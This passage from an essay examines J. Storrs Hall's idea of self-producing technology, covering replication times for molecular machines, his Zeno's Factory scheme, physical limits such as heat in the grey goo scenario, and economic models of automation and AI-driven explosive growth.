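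Freitas and Merkle repeated the comparison with assumptions they considered more conservative. Their conveyors move at five millimetres a second, two thousand times slower than Hall's, but their arms place 500,000 atoms a second, much faster than Hall's. They also gave both systems the same starting size.

| | Starting size (atoms) | Generation time | Generations to macroscopic output | Total time |
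|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall's arm | 10⁷ | 28 hours | 60 | 69 days |
| Hall's mills | 2 × 10¹² | 2 milliseconds | 17 | 34 milliseconds |
| Freitas and Merkle's arms | 5 × 10¹¹ | 40 seconds | 32 | 21 minutes |
| Freitas and Merkle's mills | 5 × 10¹¹ | 1 second | 28 | 28 seconds |

Hall's mills copy themselves fifty million times faster than his arm, while Freitas and Merkle's mills are only forty times faster than their arms. Freitas and Merkle add that Drexler's figures can give copying times of about three seconds for mills and five for arms. The argument for specialisation is therefore sound, but the size of the benefit depends almost entirely on assumed speeds that nobody can yet measure. Specialisation also has drawbacks. Mills make a narrower range of products and require more designs, and a new mill can't contribute until its companion mills are ready, whereas a new arm can start on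 whatever job comes next.

Living things give some idea of which speeds are plausible. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), fruit flies can double their biomass in less than a week, duckweed in less than 48 hours, and the bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* in less than ten minutes. Hall's arm would be faster than duckweed but slower than the bacterium, while his mills would be about 300,000 times faster than the bacterium.

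Mehta and Kondev tried to derive the shortest possible doubling time for chemical life from the constants of physics. Their answer depends heavily on the energy barrier each reaction has to cross. A barrier of 0.4 electronvolts gives about ten seconds, 0.5 gives about eight minutes, and 1 gives about three thousand years. Their estimate assumes that molecules find each other by drifting through a fluid, so it does not rule out Hall's mills, which would carry molecules to the right place. But no known replicator doubles in anywhere near two milliseconds.

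### When to stop copying

At some point the machines have to stop copying themselves and start making something else. Switching too early leaves too few machines to do the job quickly, while switching too late wastes time on building machines that the job didn't need.

Suppose the product takes *S* operations to build. One machine performs *s* operations in a generation, so it would finish the product in (*S*/*s*)*g* seconds. After *n* generations there are 2ⁿ machines, and if they can share the work perfectly, the total time is

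*T*(*n*) = *ng* + (*S*/*s*)*g*/2ⁿ

The first term is the time spent copying, which increases by *g* with each generation. The second is the time spent on the product, which halves with each generation. To find the minimum, we differentiate with respect to *n* and set the result to zero, which gives

2ⁿ*s* = *S* ln 2

The left side is the combined size of all the machines, and ln 2 is about 0.69, so Hall's rule is to stop copying when the machines add up to about 69% of the size of the product.

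We can also see this without calculus. One more doubling takes one generation and halves the time needed to make the product. It saves time only if the product would otherwise take more than two generations, which is true only while the machines add up to less than half of the product.

Hall's example product is the complex factory. It contains 200,000 times as many atoms as the simple arm, so a single arm would take more than 600 years to build it. The table gives the time for different numbers of doublings.

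| Doublings | Arms | Generations spent on the factory | Total generations | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 195.3 | 205.3 | 238 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 6.1 | 21.1 | 24.4 |
| 17 | 131,072 | 1.5 | 18.5 | 21.4 |
| 18 | 262,144 | 0.8 | 18.8 | 21.7 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.2 | 20.2 | 23.4 |

Seventeen doublings are best, and at that point the arms add up to 66% of the factory, as close to 69% as a whole number of doublings allows. The exact number hardly matters, since going three doublings too far adds only two days. The assumption of perfect sharing matters more, because it requires more than 130,000 arms to work on one object without getting in each other's way. Hall considers it crucial to design machines that can cooperate like this.

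Once the first complex factory exists, it reaches macroscopic output in another 34 milliseconds. Hall's two-stage plan therefore takes about three weeks in total, whereas the arms would need 69 days if they only copied themselves.

### Zeno's Factory

If one change of design saves almost seven weeks, a series of smaller changes might save more. Hall imagines a series in which each machine is 5.8 times the size of the last and copies itself twice as fast. The figure 5.8 comes from the 69% rule, because four machines of one design add up to 69% of the size of one machine of the next. So each design should double twice, to four machines, and then build one machine of the next design.

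With the simple arm as the first design, two doublings take 56 hours, and the four arms then need another 40 hours to build the second machine, for a total of about 100 hours. The second machine is twice as fast, so it takes about 50 hours to reach the third, which takes about 25 hours to reach the fourth. However many designs there are, the total never exceeds

100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … = 200 hours

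This is a little over eight days on Hall's figures, slightly less than the "week and a half" he states. He named the scheme "Zeno's Factory" after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.

The series doesn't have to be very long, because the eighteenth machine would reach macroscopic output on its own. Hall notes that the generation time falls to about that of the complex factory at around the 25th design. This is correct, since 24 halvings reduce 28 hours to six milliseconds, but the 25th design would be much larger than the complex factory. It would contain 10⁷ × 5.8²⁴, or about 2 × 10²⁵, atoms. If these were carbon, it would weigh about 400 grams, ten trillion times as much as the complex factory.

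In Foresight Institute's *Limited, expensive nanofactories*, Hall later called the growth of such a system "a true singularity", because a graph of its size approaches a vertical line at a fixed date. He guessed that once a complicated desktop nanofactory existed, people would be within a month of replacing the Earth's entire infrastructure.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, found that when AI systems build better AI systems, growth can reach a vertical line, becoming infinite at a fixed date, only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If the generation time is fixed, only so many generations fit into a year, so the total at the end of the year is finite however much each one adds. Even a shrinking generation time is not always enough. If the *k*th step took 100/*k* hours (100, 50, 33, 25 and so on), the sum of the steps would have no upper limit and there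 would be no fixed date. Zeno's Factory has one because each step takes half as long as the last. Ord expects growth to stop accelerating when the generation time can't get any shorter, so the vertical line marks a date before which the model must fail.

Larger machines are also unlikely to be faster. Freitas and Merkle describe a later analysis in which Hall found the opposite for factories where small machines make parts for larger machines of the same shape. If such a factory doubles in length, width and height, its mass increases eightfold but its output only fourfold, so it takes twice as long to produce its own mass. In general, the time increases with the cube root of the mass. A factory 5.8 times larger would therefore be 1.8 times slower, but in Zeno's Factory it has to be twice as fast. Better engineering would have to make up the difference, a factor of 3.6, at every step.

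Hall concludes that the limit on the whole scheme is the time it takes to produce those designs. On his schedule, the factory reaches the eighth design with about an hour and a half left and builds the next seventeen in that time. All the designs have to be ready before the factory starts. Engineers could not test most of them in advance, because the machines that would build them would not exist yet. A single faulty design would stop the series until someone fixed it.

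The comparison with plain copying also depends on whether the designs are ready. While engineers design the second machine, the first can keep copying itself, and it reaches macroscopic output in 69 days. If the second design takes a year, it comes too late to help reach that goal. Zeno's Factory would thus need a designer that works about as fast as the factory does, which is one reason AI matters to Hall's argument.

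### What ends exponential growth

Exponential growth can't continue forever, even with good designs. Freitas and Merkle say it requires plentiful materials, energy and information, somewhere to put the waste, room to spread, and few enough losses. When one of these conditions fails, growth may slow to a different pattern or stop.

Machines that cannot move soon run out of room. Suppose square factories cover a flat surface like tiles, and each builds its copies in the spaces next to it. There are 16 after four generations, but the ones in the middle have neighbours on every side and can't build any more. Only those at the edge can continue, and the edge grows more slowly than the area. In a layout that Freitas and Merkle quote, the number after *n* generations is 2*n*² − 6*n* + 8 from the fourth generation on. This gives 148 factories after ten generations and 688 after twenty, compared with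 1,024 and more than a million if the number kept doubling. Starting at several widely separated places postpones the problem. Machines that can travel do better, but a population that spreads outwards in every direction can't grow faster than its members can reach new sites.

The supply of energy and materials also limits growth. Mehta and Kondev note that some bacteria deep in the Earth's crust, where energy is scarce, take years to double. A shortage of a single ingredient is enough to slow the whole system. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) estimated that a shortage of sulphur could make some molecular machines take up to 41 times as long to copy themselves in the natural environment.

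The supply of instructions can also limit growth. When all of Hall's arms build the same thing, broadcasting a million instructions a second is enough for any number of them. But if 131,072 arms build different parts of one factory, they need different instructions, up to 130 billion a second in total. Self-assembling parts would reduce that number, and Hall's later machines have their own computers.

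Heat may be the hardest limit to avoid. Freitas calculated its effect in the "grey goo" scenario, in which tiny machines escape and consume living matter to copy themselves. He assumed that each machine takes 100 seconds to copy itself and that building a kilogram of machines releases 100 megajoules of heat. At that rate, every kilogram of machines gives off a megawatt of heat.

A single machine of 70 million atoms would become 5 × 10¹⁰ kilograms of machines after about 95 doublings, in less than three hours. This is only 0.001% of the mass of all living things, but at 100 seconds per doubling, another 17 doublings would consume the rest in less than half an hour. However, after the first 95 doublings the machines would already give off about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, more than a quarter of the power that the Earth receives from the Sun. They could not give off more without raising the average surface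 temperature above 300 kelvin (27°C). To stay within that limit, they could add only a fixed mass per second from then on, so each doubling would take twice as long as the one before. Freitas estimates that the last 17 doublings would take about seven months. To keep the warming to about 4°C, the whole process would have to take about 20 months.

These times depend on how efficient the machines are. Freitas quotes Drexler's claim that in theory a machine could release as little as 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which would make the final doublings a thousand times faster, but Freitas knew of no design that could do this.

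Zeno's Factory would have the same problem on a much smaller scale. The 25th machine weighs about 400 grams, fits in one hand, and produces its own weight every six milliseconds, or about 70 kilograms a second. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, it would give off seven gigawatts, as much waste heat as several large power stations. Even at Drexler's theoretical minimum it would give off seven megawatts, so it would probably melt or burn unless it ran far more slowly than Hall's series requires.

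## From self-production to revolutionary change

Hall never listed the premises of his argument, but getting from self-production to a revolution takes five of them:

1. A technology whose products do not help make the next ones advances only as fast as outside effort pushes it.
2. A technology whose products do help forms a feedback loop with a gain above one.
3. The loop grows faster than the economy around it.
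4. It runs for enough doublings to matter.
5. What it makes is widely useful.

Loop gain is the new productive capacity that one unit of capacity yields when fed back into production. Suppose each machine in a factory builds 0.8 new machines before it wears out. A hundred machines then build 80, those build 64, and after ten generations about 11 are left. If each machine builds 1.2 instead, the same hundred grow to about 620 in that time. The loop sustains its own growth only if the gain exceeds one.

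A loop with a gain above one grows, but its speed also depends on how long each generation takes. With a gain of 1.2, the factory grows by 20% a year if a generation takes one year, but by less than 2% a year if it takes ten. The third premise therefore needs its own support. Foresight Institute made the same point when it announced its 2010 conference, writing that "at issue is the value of the exponent" and comparing growth of up to 7% a year in economies with up to 70% in computing.

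The same figures show what the fourth premise requires. A loop that grows at 70% a year inside an economy that grows at 7% gets about 59% larger each year relative to the rest of the economy. If it starts at a hundredth the size of the rest, it catches up in about ten years. If it starts at a millionth, it needs about thirty years. If that smaller loop runs out of room, materials or cooling after the first ten years, it will have reached only a ten-thousandth of the size of the rest.

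### Tools for making tools

The first premise is close to true by definition, but "outside effort" is a broad term. Sales of a successful product pay for the engineers who design its successor, even if the product itself doesn't help them design it. The iPod, one of Hall's examples of a technology without autogeny, funded its successors this way. A technology can therefore fail his test and still speed up its own development through its profits.

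The second premise has a bigger problem, because a product can help make its successor and still leave the gain far below 1. Yudkowsky's example is an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions and makes them run faster. Programmers can run it on its own code. The compiler might then run 50% faster, but it would be no better at optimizing than before, so a second pass would not make it any faster.

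*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects posts from five years earlier in which the two argued about how fast an AI could improve itself. Hanson opened by defining one type of tool as "aiding" another if people use the first to improve the second. These relations can form cycles, as when engineers design chips using software that runs on chips. Hanson thought that short, strong cycles sometimes produce a storm of mutual improvement, but that these storms usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

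Hanson then imagined a company called UberTool. It spends millions on a set of tools that improve each other, keeps the improvements to itself, and emerges only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart's project, which he discussed the next day on his blog, Overcoming Bias. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that a team use computer tools to rapidly improve those same tools. His team built a working hypertext system, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and email. He had chosen the most powerful invention of the century and understood in detail what its tools would look like. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools had not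 made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson's explanation was that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that seeing modern software in advance would have helped Engelbart much.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was "insufficiently recursive". He compared improvements to neutrons in a pile of uranium, where each fission releases neutrons that cause, on average, *k* further fissions. The reaction grows if *k* is above one and dies out if it is below. He put the *k* of Engelbart's tools well below one, for two reasons.

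- Most of the work happens in the head. Suppose Engelbart thought that a tenfold larger share of the labour of writing went into fighting the typewriter than really did. Then an expected gain of 20% from cutting and pasting text becomes 2%, because the software does nothing for the brain processes that come up with good sentences.
- Most of the progress comes from elsewhere. If a company creates only 1% of the progress it uses, making its own researchers 50% more productive speeds up its progress by only 0.5%.

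If a 50% boost in productivity leads to a further 10% and then a further 1%, productivity rises by about two thirds in total and then levels off. That is a good result for a business, but it won't let a small company overtake an outside world that has a thousand times as many brains.

Hanson had asked why anyone should worry about an AI that improves itself if the UberTool plan is unreasonable. Yudkowsky answered that developing software and hardware takes human labour, which nobody can automate away as a one-time cost. If UberTool were a mind and could take over more and more of the outside world's intellectual work, "it would be a different story". The two disagreed about whether a single project could ever do this. But Engelbart's failure supports both of them on the narrower point that tools for making tools are not enough while people still do most of the work. In his 2013 technical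 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky named the returns on reinvesting mental work as the key issue.

### Machines built by machines

Economies pose the same problem for Hall on a much larger scale, because they have used machines to make machines for two centuries and have grown gradually. Foresight Institute's announcement even cites science, and machine shops that make parts for shop machines, as existing autogenous systems.

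In *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx wrote that large-scale industry at first depended on craftsmen to build its machines, and got a proper technical foundation only when it began to "construct machines by machines". He singled out the slide rest, which the engineer Henry Maudslay developed around 1800. It holds a lathe's cutting tool and guides it along the metal, a job that had previously required a skilled worker's hand. On Hall's definition, using machines to build machines was a major step towards autogeny. Yet output per person in Britain grew by only about 1% a year during Marx's lifetime.

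The Soviet economist Grigory Feldman published a growth model based on this loop in 1928, and the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis arrived at a similar one in 1953. They divided the economy into a sector that makes capital goods, such as steel and machinery, and a sector that makes consumer goods. Only the first sector makes machines, and it supplies both. If a share λ of the new machines stays in the first sector, and each unit of machinery there makes β units of new machinery a year, that sector's output grows at the rate λβ. With β at 0.3, it grows at 10% a year if planners keep a third of the new machines in the sector, and at 20% if they keep two thirds. Keeping more machines there leaves fewer for the consumer sector at first, but in the long run that sector's output grows at the same rate.

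In *The Path of Economic Growth* (1976), Adolph Lowe, a German-born economist who worked in New York, compared the role of machine tools to that of seed wheat in farming. Most capital goods, such as looms, cannot make other capital goods, but machine tools can make other machines as well as more machine tools. To grow faster, an economy therefore has to use its machine tools to make more machine tools for a while before using them for anything else. The same choice arises with Hall's arms, which can either copy themselves or build the product.

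All three had the essential part of Hall's idea long before him. India based its second five-year plan, which began in 1956, on Mahalanobis's model, and its economy grew by about 4% a year, far less than the arithmetic of reinvestment seems to allow. Shortages of food and foreign currency were part of the reason. The model also leaves workers out of its equations, on the assumption that they are so plentiful that only machines are scarce.

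### Labour as the missing input

Economists usually explain gradual growth by the fact that machines build machines but do not build the people who work with them. The standard formula for output is

*Y* = *AK*ᵅ*L*¹⁻ᵅ

where *K* is the stock of machines and other capital, *L* is the amount of labour, and *A* is the general level of technology. The exponent α is between zero and one and is often set at about a third. If we double the machines and the workers together, output doubles. If we double only the machines, output rises by just 26%, because the same people have to spread themselves over twice as much equipment.

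Suppose a country has a million workers and a million machines and produces a million units of output a year, each worth one machine. It turns 20% of its output into new machines, and 5% of its machines wear out each year. The number of workers and the level of technology stay the same.

| Machines (millions) | Output (millions) | Machines built per year (millions) | Machines worn out per year (millions) | Loop gain | Growth in machines per year |
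|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4.0 | 15% |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 7.6% |
| 4 | 1.59 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 1.6 | 2.9% |
| 8 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0% |

The loop gain here is the number of machines built for each one that wears out. It starts at four, so this economy easily satisfies the second premise. But every new machine lowers the gain, and at eight million machines the country can only replace the ones that wear out. Real economies keep growing only because their populations grow and their technology improves. If *A* rises by 1.3% a year, output per person eventually rises by about 2% a year, since some of the extra output goes into building more machines.

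Now suppose machines can do the workers' jobs as well, one machine for each worker. The best arrangement is for two thirds of the machines to work as labour and one third as equipment. Both inputs then grow with the stock of machines, the two exponents add up to one, and the formula reduces to

*Y* = *AK*

with a different constant *A*. Doubling the machines doubles output, however many there already are. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economic literature, describe full automation of production in almost the same terms as Hall, as the case in which "machines can self-replicate".

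The gain no longer falls, but growth need not be fast. In this example each machine now yields about 0.53 units of output a year. The country reinvests a fifth of that and loses 5% of its machines to wear, so it grows at 5.6% a year indefinitely. This is less than the 7% that Foresight Institute gives for ordinary economies at their best. If the country reinvested 80% of its output, which is easier to imagine when there are no workers to pay, it would grow at 37% a year and double in a little over two years. Machines that worked faster or took less output to build would have a similar effect. Self-production without human labour therefore sustains exponential growth, but the third premise depends on how much each machine produces, how much output it takes to build, and how much output is reinvested.

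Labour in this argument has to include design. Yudkowsky thought that molecular manufacturing could make much of its own supply chain unnecessary but would leave most of the engineering to be done. Programmers already have complete control over every bit in a computer, yet it takes millions of them to make the bits do what people want. His one complaint about the assumptions in *Nanosystems*, Drexler's technical book on molecular machines, was that Drexler assumed every faulty component would fail visibly, immediately and without side effects. Software faults rarely behave this way. If people still have to find the faults in molecular machines, their labour still limits the pace of development.

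If machines also did the research, *A* would grow with the stock of machines instead of staying constant. Growth could then become what economists call explosive, with the growth rate rising until the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, as it does for Zeno's Factory.

### Weak links

An economy moving from human labour to full automation goes through a long period in which machines do only some of the work. In a preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that an economy that has automated 90% of its tasks would be much less than 90% of the way to explosive growth, because production depends on its "weak links", the tasks that limit how much the rest can produce.

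How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3. The arithmetic is simplest at 0.5, where output from two equally important tasks is

*Y* = 1/(1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂)

If both tasks run at a level of 2, output is 1. If a machine makes the first task ten times as productive, output rises to 1.8. Even if the machine makes the first task infinitely productive, output rises only to 2, because the second task hasn't changed.

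The same reasoning can be used to quantify the fifth premise. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of all costs, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − *s*) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, so perfect automation of everything it now does would raise output by 2% at a σ of 0.5, and by about 1% at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider all mental work that could be done remotely on a computer, which they put at a third of the economy. Infinite productivity at this work would raise output by about 19% at a σ of 0.3 (they give 18%) and by 50% at 0.5, and would more than triple it at 0.75. A self-producing technology with a narrow range of products would therefore change little, however fast it grew.

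These are one-time gains with a fixed set of automated tasks, and Jones and Tonetti find that automating more tasks has been the main source of growth. Since 1950, machines in US private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. But if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even with machines improving just as quickly. This is evidence against any version of Hall's argument in which better machines are enough by themselves.

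The estimates rest on a shaky measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the machines' lead in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The value of σ matters less. When σ is 0.1, stopping automation in 1950 would still have reduced growth by at least 57%.

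In the model of the future, output pays for research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks. Φ measures the percentage increase in output that the loop eventually returns for each 1% increase put in. Because ideas get harder to find, research spending has to rise by 3% to produce 1% more ideas in the long run. If machines everywhere keep improving as they have in private business, 1% more ideas eventually yields just under 3% more output. The loop then returns slightly less than was put in, and Φ is 0.95. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 1% more ideas yields just over 6% more output, and Φ is about 2.

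Growth becomes explosive if Φ exceeds one. Below one, growth settles at Φ/(1 − Φ) times the growth rate of the population. That factor is 1 when Φ is 0.5, 4 when it is 0.8, and 19 when it is 0.95. The private-business version, with Φ at 0.95, therefore ends up growing at 19% a year if the population grows at 1%. This counts against using the second premise as a dividing line, because a loop with a gain just below one could still transform an economy.

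The explosion would take a very long time to arrive, though. In the private-business version, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed at its present rate. In the computer version, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Even with a loop gain of 2, the last weak links delay the explosion by about four decades.

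Some weak links might never be automated. Jones and Tonetti suggest that, for decades at least, people will probably still do tasks such as calming an elderly patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. If 5% of tasks always need people, infinite productivity at the other 95% multiplies output by about 3.6 when σ is 0.3. After that, growth falls to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of the weak links.

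The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts the framework but disputes the dates. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a post written after a talk by Jones, the blogger expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. The post responds to a version of the model whose fastest scenario reached 13% by then. The disagreement is hard to resolve from past data, because the computer industry is the fastest historical example of automation, and AI might be faster or slower.

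### When the loops add up

Jones and Tonetti model automation as a single process across the whole economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) instead models a network of research sectors, such as AI software, computer hardware and the rest of technology, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Separate sectors suit the question better, since AI companies hope to automate software research long before anyone automates work such as teaching young children.

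Their starting point is a simpler model by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, in which a machine improves at a rate that depends on how capable it already is. One can write this as

*g* = *g*₀(*A*/*A*₀)^φ

where *A* is the machine's capability, *A*₀ is its capability at the start, and *g* is its growth rate, which starts at *g*₀. If φ is zero, growth is exponential. If φ is negative, each improvement makes the next one harder to achieve and growth dies away. With φ at −0.5 and initial growth of 10% a year, for example, the rate has halved after twenty years. If φ is positive, capability becomes infinite after 1/(φ*g*₀) years. This is 20 years if φ is 0.5, but 200 years if it is 0.05.

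φ combines several forces in one number, and Davidson and colleagues separate them. The main force holding growth back is that ideas get harder to find. Two feedback loops push the other way. One is technological, as better software helps researchers to design chips, and better chips help them to develop software. The other is economic, because higher output pays for more research and more computers. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns. In their plain-language summary, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, put it in terms of money. The condition holds when every dollar the economy spends on running AI models ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

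Autogeny may not capture all the relevant feedback, because it leaves out the economic loop. By Hall's definition, an AI that buys chips with its earnings isn't producing itself, but the purchase still adds to the gain if the chip factory can expand. If the number of chips is fixed, the money only raises their price.

To check whether the condition holds in this model, one needs to know labour's share of income, how quickly returns to research diminish in each technology, and the share of tasks that machines have taken over in each sector. Using published estimates for the first two, Davidson and colleagues find that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, while automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. The last few percentage points have such a large effect for the same reason that Φ does between 0.8 and 1.

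The effect of automation also depends on the sector. Returns to research have diminished much more slowly in hardware than elsewhere, so automating a task in hardware research brings explosive growth closer by about ten times as much as automating a task in the production of final goods. In one simple simulation where machines do all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, the model reaches infinity within six years.

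Davidson and colleagues' figures of thirteen per cent and six years seem to contradict Jones and Tonetti's estimate that infinite productivity in all software tasks would add a per cent or two to output. The results differ partly because Jones and Tonetti model perfecting only the software that the economy already uses, whereas Davidson and colleagues model automating the research that improves AI, with the improved AI then used in other sectors and in further research.

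But most of the difference comes from the weak links. The 13% figure assumes that tasks combine as capital and labour do in the formula *Y* = *AK*ᵅ*L*¹⁻ᵅ, which corresponds to a σ of one. Under that assumption, no task ever becomes a bottleneck. Doubling AI's work always raises output by the same percentage, even if human work stays fixed and AI is already doing a million times more than people. With a σ below one, extra AI work becomes less and less valuable as human tasks become the constraint, and the growth it causes trails off. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening". They consider bottlenecks important to the economics of AI, and say that their six-year calculation leaves them out.

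They also show that growth can still be explosive with bottlenecks if machines take over new tasks quickly enough. The same is true in Jones and Tonetti's own simulations, where income becomes infinite once the last weak links are gone. So the two papers differ less on the condition for explosive growth than on when it could happen. The 13% threshold is how little automation would be needed if the remaining tasks never held back production. In real production they do, so the threshold is not a forecast that growth will take off when AI can do an eighth of all work. An economy only just past the threshold might also take many decades to show explosive growth. In the simpler equation, cutting φ from 0.5 to 0.05 postpones infinity from 20 years to 200.

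## Nanotechnology under the test

Hall developed his test with nanotechnology in mind, because molecular manufacturing is almost useless until its machines can multiply. Even Smalley agreed, and in a 2001 article in *Scientific American* he described an assembler that would take 19 million years to make about 30 grams of anything, despite being ten million times faster than Hall's simplest arm. By contrast, *Nanotechnology's spring* (Works in Progress, 2022) reports that Hall and Freitas independently estimated that mature nanotechnology could rebuild every building, road, vehicle and factory in the United States in about a week.

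### Feynman's workshop and Drexler's proteins

Feynman's route to such machines began with the mechanical hands used in the nuclear industry. Operators moved levers, and the hands copied the movements to handle radioactive objects at a distance. Feynman proposed making the hands a quarter of the usual size. The operator would use them to make a quarter-size lathe and other tools, and then use those to make another set of hands, a sixteenth of the original size. Repeating this enough times would bring the workshop down to the scale of atoms.

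In Foresight Institute's *The nanotechnology we were promised*, Hall estimated how long this might take. An engineer won a prize from Feynman in 1960 for an electric motor with a radius of 195 micrometres. A motor that Drexler later designed on paper happens to have a radius of 195 nanometres, which is a thousand times smaller, or about five fourfold reductions. Hall imagined a programme, never actually funded, that spent a billion dollars a year on the problem from 1989, enough to pay for a thousand small teams. Allowing four years for each reduction, he guessed that the odds of success by 2009 were 50% or better.

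Hall also wanted a strict milestone for each step. A team could claim to have reached a given scale only after demonstrating a complete closed-loop manufacturing base at that scale, which makes autogeny the measure of progress. Nobody is known to have met this standard, even at quarter scale.

Hall sketched the necessary workshop in Foresight Institute's *Scaling KSRM Design Considerations*. It would have a machine that builds up parts from deposited material, a milling machine to finish them, and a pair of robot arms. Making smaller copies is easier in one way, because machines that print parts have trouble making anything as large as themselves. But the last workshop in the series would have to make copies of its own size. The methods would also have to change as the workshops got smaller. Molten metal cools too quickly at small scales, for instance, so the workshop might have to switch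 to a form of electroplating. Hall thought that RepRap, a desktop printer that makes some of its own parts, might be a starting point.

In 1981 Drexler pointed out that proteins already work as motors, cables, pumps and other machine parts, so engineers who could design proteins could build molecular machines. Cells also make proteins quickly. Works in Progress reports that a human ribosome joins about two amino acids a second, while a laboratory synthesizer takes two and a half minutes for each one. Drexler expected protein machines to build a second generation of machines from stiffer materials that could work without water, and he expected these machines to lead to assemblers.

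Hall preferred Feynman's route because it keeps a working factory at every stage. An engineer who invents a new actuator at ordinary size can put it into a machine the same day. Nanoscale devices mostly remain isolated laboratory results because there are no everyday tools at that scale to make them in quantity and fit them together.

### A ladder from hammers to factories

In his 2010 slides, Hall ranked devices by what they can do as well as by size. The lowest level is for objects that only have a useful shape. The next levels are for devices with moving parts, powered devices, productive devices, and finally general devices, which can make a wide range of things. The table applies these levels to current nanotechnology.

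| Rung | Everyday example | Nanoscale example |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Hammer | Nanotubes, fine powders, most DNA origami |
| Moving parts | Wagon | DNA hinges |
| Powered | Car | DNA rotary motors |
| Productive | Factory | Ribosomes |
| General | Machine shop | Drexler's nanofactory, a design only |

DNA origami folds a long strand of DNA into a chosen shape using many short strands. Most of the structures are static, but some move. In 2022 researchers in Munich reported a DNA motor that turns in an alternating electric field. A few artificial devices have reached the productive rung in a rudimentary way. In 2010 a group at New York University built a DNA assembly line in which a walking molecule collected gold particles from three stations. The researchers had to drive it one step at a time by adding more DNA.

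Computer chips don't fit the ladder neatly, since they are powered but have no moving parts. They are not productive in the relevant sense either. Each transistor still contains tens of thousands of atoms, which the factory handles in bulk. Freitas and Merkle also point out that a chip factory cannot make another chip factory, and they say this is why each generation of factories costs more than the last.

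Government programmes used a different scale. The planning documents for the US National Nanotechnology Initiative described building large structures atom by atom, but once the programme was running, it defined the field by size, as anything between 1 and 100 nanometres, which included fine powders and nanotubes. Mihail Roco, who helped lead the initiative, later described four generations of products, which the Foresight Institute summarized as passive nanostructures, active nanostructures, three-dimensional nanosystems and molecular nanosystems. The names describe how complex a product is, so a field could advance through all four generations without making any product that helps to build its successor.

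### Factories without replicators

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which seems to contradict Hall. They argued that molecular manufacturing could expand its output exponentially without any self-replicating machines. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler wrote that non-replicating systems would be simpler and more efficient.

They rejected the free-standing replicator, a tiny machine that contains everything it needs to copy itself. They proposed a factory of specialized machines fixed in place, which would take in prepared chemicals, power and instructions. This was Drexler's own design of 1991 and 1992. Freitas and Merkle explain that no single device in it can replicate, but the devices together can make every device in the factory.

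Hall's formal definition applies to this kind of system. Suppose a factory has mills that make parts, arms that build mills and assembly lines, and assembly lines that build arms. Its three capital edges run from arms to mills, from arms to assembly lines, and from assembly lines to arms. Every kind of machine has a builder inside the factory, so the factory is self-replicating by Hall's definition, although no machine builds its own kind.

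Phoenix and Drexler were therefore describing individual machines, while Hall was describing the whole system. Hall had said in 1999 that machines sharing a common infrastructure need not each be able to replicate, which he considered an advantage because it makes each one easier to design. But a nanofactory is autogenous only if its products include the machinery for more nanofactories, so one that could make only shoes would fail the test even if it built them with atomic precision.

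A better objection to Hall is that something other than the arms could make the copies. His threshold for macroscopic output requires 10¹⁸ simple arms. That is less than two millionths of a mole, and chemists routinely make identical molecules in far larger numbers. A typical piece of DNA origami has a molecular weight of about five million, so 10¹⁸ of them would weigh about eight grams. If someone designed a DNA arm that could place atoms, chemists and bacteria could supply the DNA, the arms could fold themselves, and no arm would have to build another. No such arm exists, and DNA may be too flexible to place atoms. Still, molecular manufacturing could in principle reach useful quantities without being autogenous.

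### Grey goo

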